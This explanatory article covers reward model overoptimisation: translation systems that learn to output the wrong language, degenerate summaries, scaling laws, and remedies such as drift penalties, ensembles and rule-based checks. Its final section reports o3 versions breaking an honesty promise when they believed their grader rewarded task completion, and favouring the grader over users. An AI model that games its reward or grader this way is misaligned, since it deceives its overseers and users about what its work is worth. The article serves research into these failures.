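Selecting the best of eight candidates can spread such errors quickly. Suppose 1% of a system's translations are in the wrong language and these always get the highest score. The chance that at least one of eight candidates is in the wrong language is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%, so 7.7% of the translations kept for training have the fault. If the system then makes the error at that rate, the share rises to 47% in the next round and 99% in the one after that. Real training is slower, because one round changes the system only partly and a faulty translation doesn't always win. He et al. saw a similar pattern, with error rates that stayed low for much of the training and then surged.

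Translation quality fell most in the 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB-200 when it was trained on Ukrainian paired with English and Czech. Quality was measured with BLEURT and COMET, two learned metrics that compare a translation with a reference, neither of which supplied the reward.

| Direction | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | BLEURT after, with penalties | COMET before | COMET after | COMET after, with penalties |
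|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to Ukrainian | 70.2 | 72.5 | 71.3 | 83.1 | 85.2 | 84.5 |
| Ukrainian to English | 62.7 | 33.2 | 67.0 | 71.1 | 64.7 | 77.7 |
| Ukrainian to Czech | 61.5 | 29.7 | 70.3 | 73.2 | 70.5 | 83.1 |
| Czech to Ukrainian | 43.4 | 30.1 | 55.1 | 57.3 | 73.8 | 72.0 |
| Average | 59.4 | 41.4 | 65.9 | 71.2 | 73.6 | 79.3 |

The average BLEURT score fell by 18 points, and when the researchers read the output, they found that much of it was in the wrong language. The average COMET score rose slightly, even though COMET compares the output with a reference. From Czech to Ukrainian, COMET even scored the damaged system above the repaired one. He and colleagues suspect that COMET shares weaknesses with COMET-QE, which has a similar design. BLEURT isn't fully independent of COMET-QE either, because metrics and reward models in this field mostly learn from the same WMT ratings.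 He and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training on BLEURT led to similar failures.

The fix was to set a translation's reward to minus infinity if the translation was far too long or short for its source, or if a language identifier assigned it to the wrong language, so the loop could never select it. The average BLEURT score then rose to 65.9, well above its starting value.

With COMET-QE-DA as the reward, overoptimisation occurred in three of the four combinations of system and languages, where BLEURT fell at some stage while the reward rose. The exception was LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, on the Ukrainian pairs. It did not need the rules, improving from 58.6 to 69.6 without them and to 69.5 with them.

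Professional translators also checked LLaMA-2's translations between English and Chinese. They judged the translations produced after training with the rules to be as good as or better than those produced before reward training in 92.5% of cases into Chinese and 87.3% into English. Training without the rules had also worked well for these languages, so the figures are weak evidence of how good the repaired Ukrainian and Czech translations were.

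### Summaries that people rejected

Stiennon and colleagues had already measured the whole rise and fall in quality with human raters in 2020. They trained several generators on an early version of their reward model, each with a different strength of drift penalty, and asked raters to compare the results with the posters' own summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the reward was negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

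The summaries from one heavily trained generator all followed nearly the same bizarre template. Someone "stubbornly postponees" something "despite tried reasonable compromise offer???", this is "negatively effecting" some part of the writer's life, and the text ends in a plea such as "pls halp". Each summary still conveyed the rough gist of its post, whether that was about a broken fridge or taking up gymnastics. The generator had reached a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting point, or more than 5 per token for a 48-token summary. The summaries that people had compared can have included hardly any like these.

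Optimizing for ROUGE worked less well than optimizing for a learned reward. The researchers sampled up to 2,048 summaries of each post from a model trained only on references, then selected the one that scored highest on either ROUGE or a learned reward. This method trains no generator, so only the score differed. With ROUGE, human preference for the selected summaries peaked at fewer candidates and at a much lower level than with any learned reward.

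### The scaling law of 2022

Tracing such curves with human raters is expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general requests. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the gold score.

They measured distance from the starting generator as d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gain in gold score followed one formula for choosing the best of n outputs and another for reinforcement learning:

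$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

Here α describes the early improvement and β how quickly errors in the learned reward reduce it (this β is unrelated to the drift penalty). The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, with a gain of 1. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n, so d = 2 corresponds to about 150 candidates. With 22,000 candidates, d is 3 and the gain drops to 0.75.

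Gao and colleagues had proposed the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000. They also found that:

- Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and higher.
- With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped, whereas four passes through the same data were no better than one.
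- A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

The gold model is a convenient substitute for people, but it makes the results look better than they would with human raters. Its judgments are always consistent, and because it is also a reward model, it may share some of the smaller models' errors, which would hide them. The experiment also leaves out any gap between raters' labels and what people really want.

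### Measurements since then

The pattern also appears in methods that Gao and colleagues didn't test. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to results from methods such as DPO, which train the generator on preferences without a separate reward model. GPT-4 judged the answers. The formula had half the error of a simple quadratic in KL divergence, but a quadratic in d did about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain.

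*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found overoptimisation when rewards were based on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. A model trained on medical questions reached its peak score of 31.2% on a separate, harder health test around step 240. That score then declined, while the training score rose to 72%. On science questions, the score on a separate test fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

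How much further can a developer go with more human comparisons? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the true gain in reward. Apart from constants, it is

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. If K is much larger than log M, the extra freedom brings no further true gain and exposes the generator to the reward model's errors. If K is much smaller, some of the information in the comparisons goes to waste.

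They tested how the gain depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and values of M from 600 to 300,000. For each M, they picked the number of candidates that gave the highest gold score. The square root of log M accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in these highest scores, though log M fitted equally well for the smallest reward models. Either way, returns diminish steeply. If the gain were proportional to the square root of log M, increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the gain by only 40%.

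The derivation assumes that a comparison carries no information about answers outside the pair, whereas a real reward model generalises to similar texts. The formula fits anyway, which is encouraging, but Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested it with human preferences or by training a generator.

### Limiting how far the generator moves

The drift penalty is the most common safeguard. It works in the example with three answers, where a β of 0.1 gives better results than weaker penalties. But it leaves the reward model's errors in place and penalizes good changes as much as bad ones. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a generator at a given distance from its starting point had the same gold score with or without the penalty, so the penalty was equivalent to stopping training early. They warn that this result could depend heavily on their training settings.

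A developer can't tell from the learned reward when to stop training, so someone has to judge the output, or the developer needs a second score that doesn't share the reward's weaknesses. COMET was apparently such a score in He and colleagues' experiments.

### Improving the reward model

Other remedies are meant to correct the reward itself. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists ensembles, further rounds of preference collection and alternative training objectives as examples.

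Fresh ratings address the cause most directly because people judge the outputs that the generator has learned to write. Stiennon and colleagues trained their final reward models on roughly 65,000 comparisons, about 12,000 of which included summaries from generators trained with the previous reward model. In such comparisons, people can reject a text that the old reward model overrated, and the new one learns from their choice.

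Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal steps and trains a new reward model before each, the final gain increases by

$$\beta\, d \log k$$

Going from one round to two therefore helps as much as going from two to four, or from four to eight. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, which Gao and colleagues did not test. In experiments by Wolf and colleagues, cited in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation, but the gains shrank from round to round, which agrees with the general prediction. Every round also requires more human work, and raters may favour text with a fault they don't notice.

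An ensemble combines several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose three models score a correct translation 2.8, 3.0 and 2.6, and a padded one 5.6, 1.9 and 2.2. The padded translation has the higher average (3.2 against 2.8), but the correct one wins if the developer uses each translation's lowest score (2.6 against 1.9). An ensemble doesn't help when all its models make the same mistake, which is likely if they were trained on the same ratings. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, state in the title of their study that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

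Combining different kinds of scorer should help more, but they can still miss the same error. LaBSE, which Garcia-Estrada and colleagues paired with COMET-Kiwi, compares meaning regardless of language, so it can't penalize a faithful translation into the wrong language.

### Explicit checks

The rules in He et al. worked well because the errors were easy to define. A program can measure length exactly and almost always identify a major language correctly. The researchers admit that the rules don't catch hallucinations, meaning fluent invented content of normal length, and that language identifiers are unreliable for languages with very little written text. Reward models also have the fewest ratings for those languages. A developer has to know about a fault before writing a rule against it, so someone still has to read the output to find faults.

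Rules can also correct a symptom without fixing its cause. In the 2024 study of methods like DPO, correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the starting model, but didn't reduce overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

### Models that act on beliefs about their grader

He and colleagues' translation system exploited its scorer by learning to write more of what had scored well, which required no notion of a scorer. A language model that knows it is being trained could instead work out what its grader rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. The study, by Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

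Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that optimises for its grader's approval and one that follows its developers' intentions behave alike as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which said that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

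| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it believed the grader would reward. A second experiment used matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 coding tests, o3 increasingly chose the grader's preference over users' and over that of OpenAI's leadership as training went on. Its choices changed much less when the documents described conflicting preferences of two other authorities, so the trend isn't just a growing tendency to obey documents. The method also correctly identified which authority the researchers had trained each of three other models to please.

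None of this work tested a reward model fitted to human ratings. The grader in the documents was an automatic program for scoring code, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tried. They expect reward-seeking to be strongest in coding, where it is often obvious what earns a high score, and suggest that a chat model trained on human feedback might be more aware of its reward in conversation. The honesty result comes from comparing only two stages of a single run, and a finished model would also have had safety training.

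The nearest evidence on reward models is an experiment by Marks and colleagues (2025), which Højmark and colleagues cite. It used invented documents to teach models what reward models supposedly score highly, and the models then behaved accordingly. This shows that a generator can act on what it has learned about a reward model, but the experiment taught the models this information deliberately. It is still unknown whether ordinary training on a reward fitted to ratings makes a generator more likely to act on what it has learned about its scorer.

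If a generator does learn to seek reward itself, penalties and fresh ratings would not be enough. They correct which outputs the reward model scores highly, but the generator would follow the corrected reward only as long as it predicted that its output would be graded. Gao and colleagues excluded this possibility in 2022 because their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model on purpose, and they warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that could.
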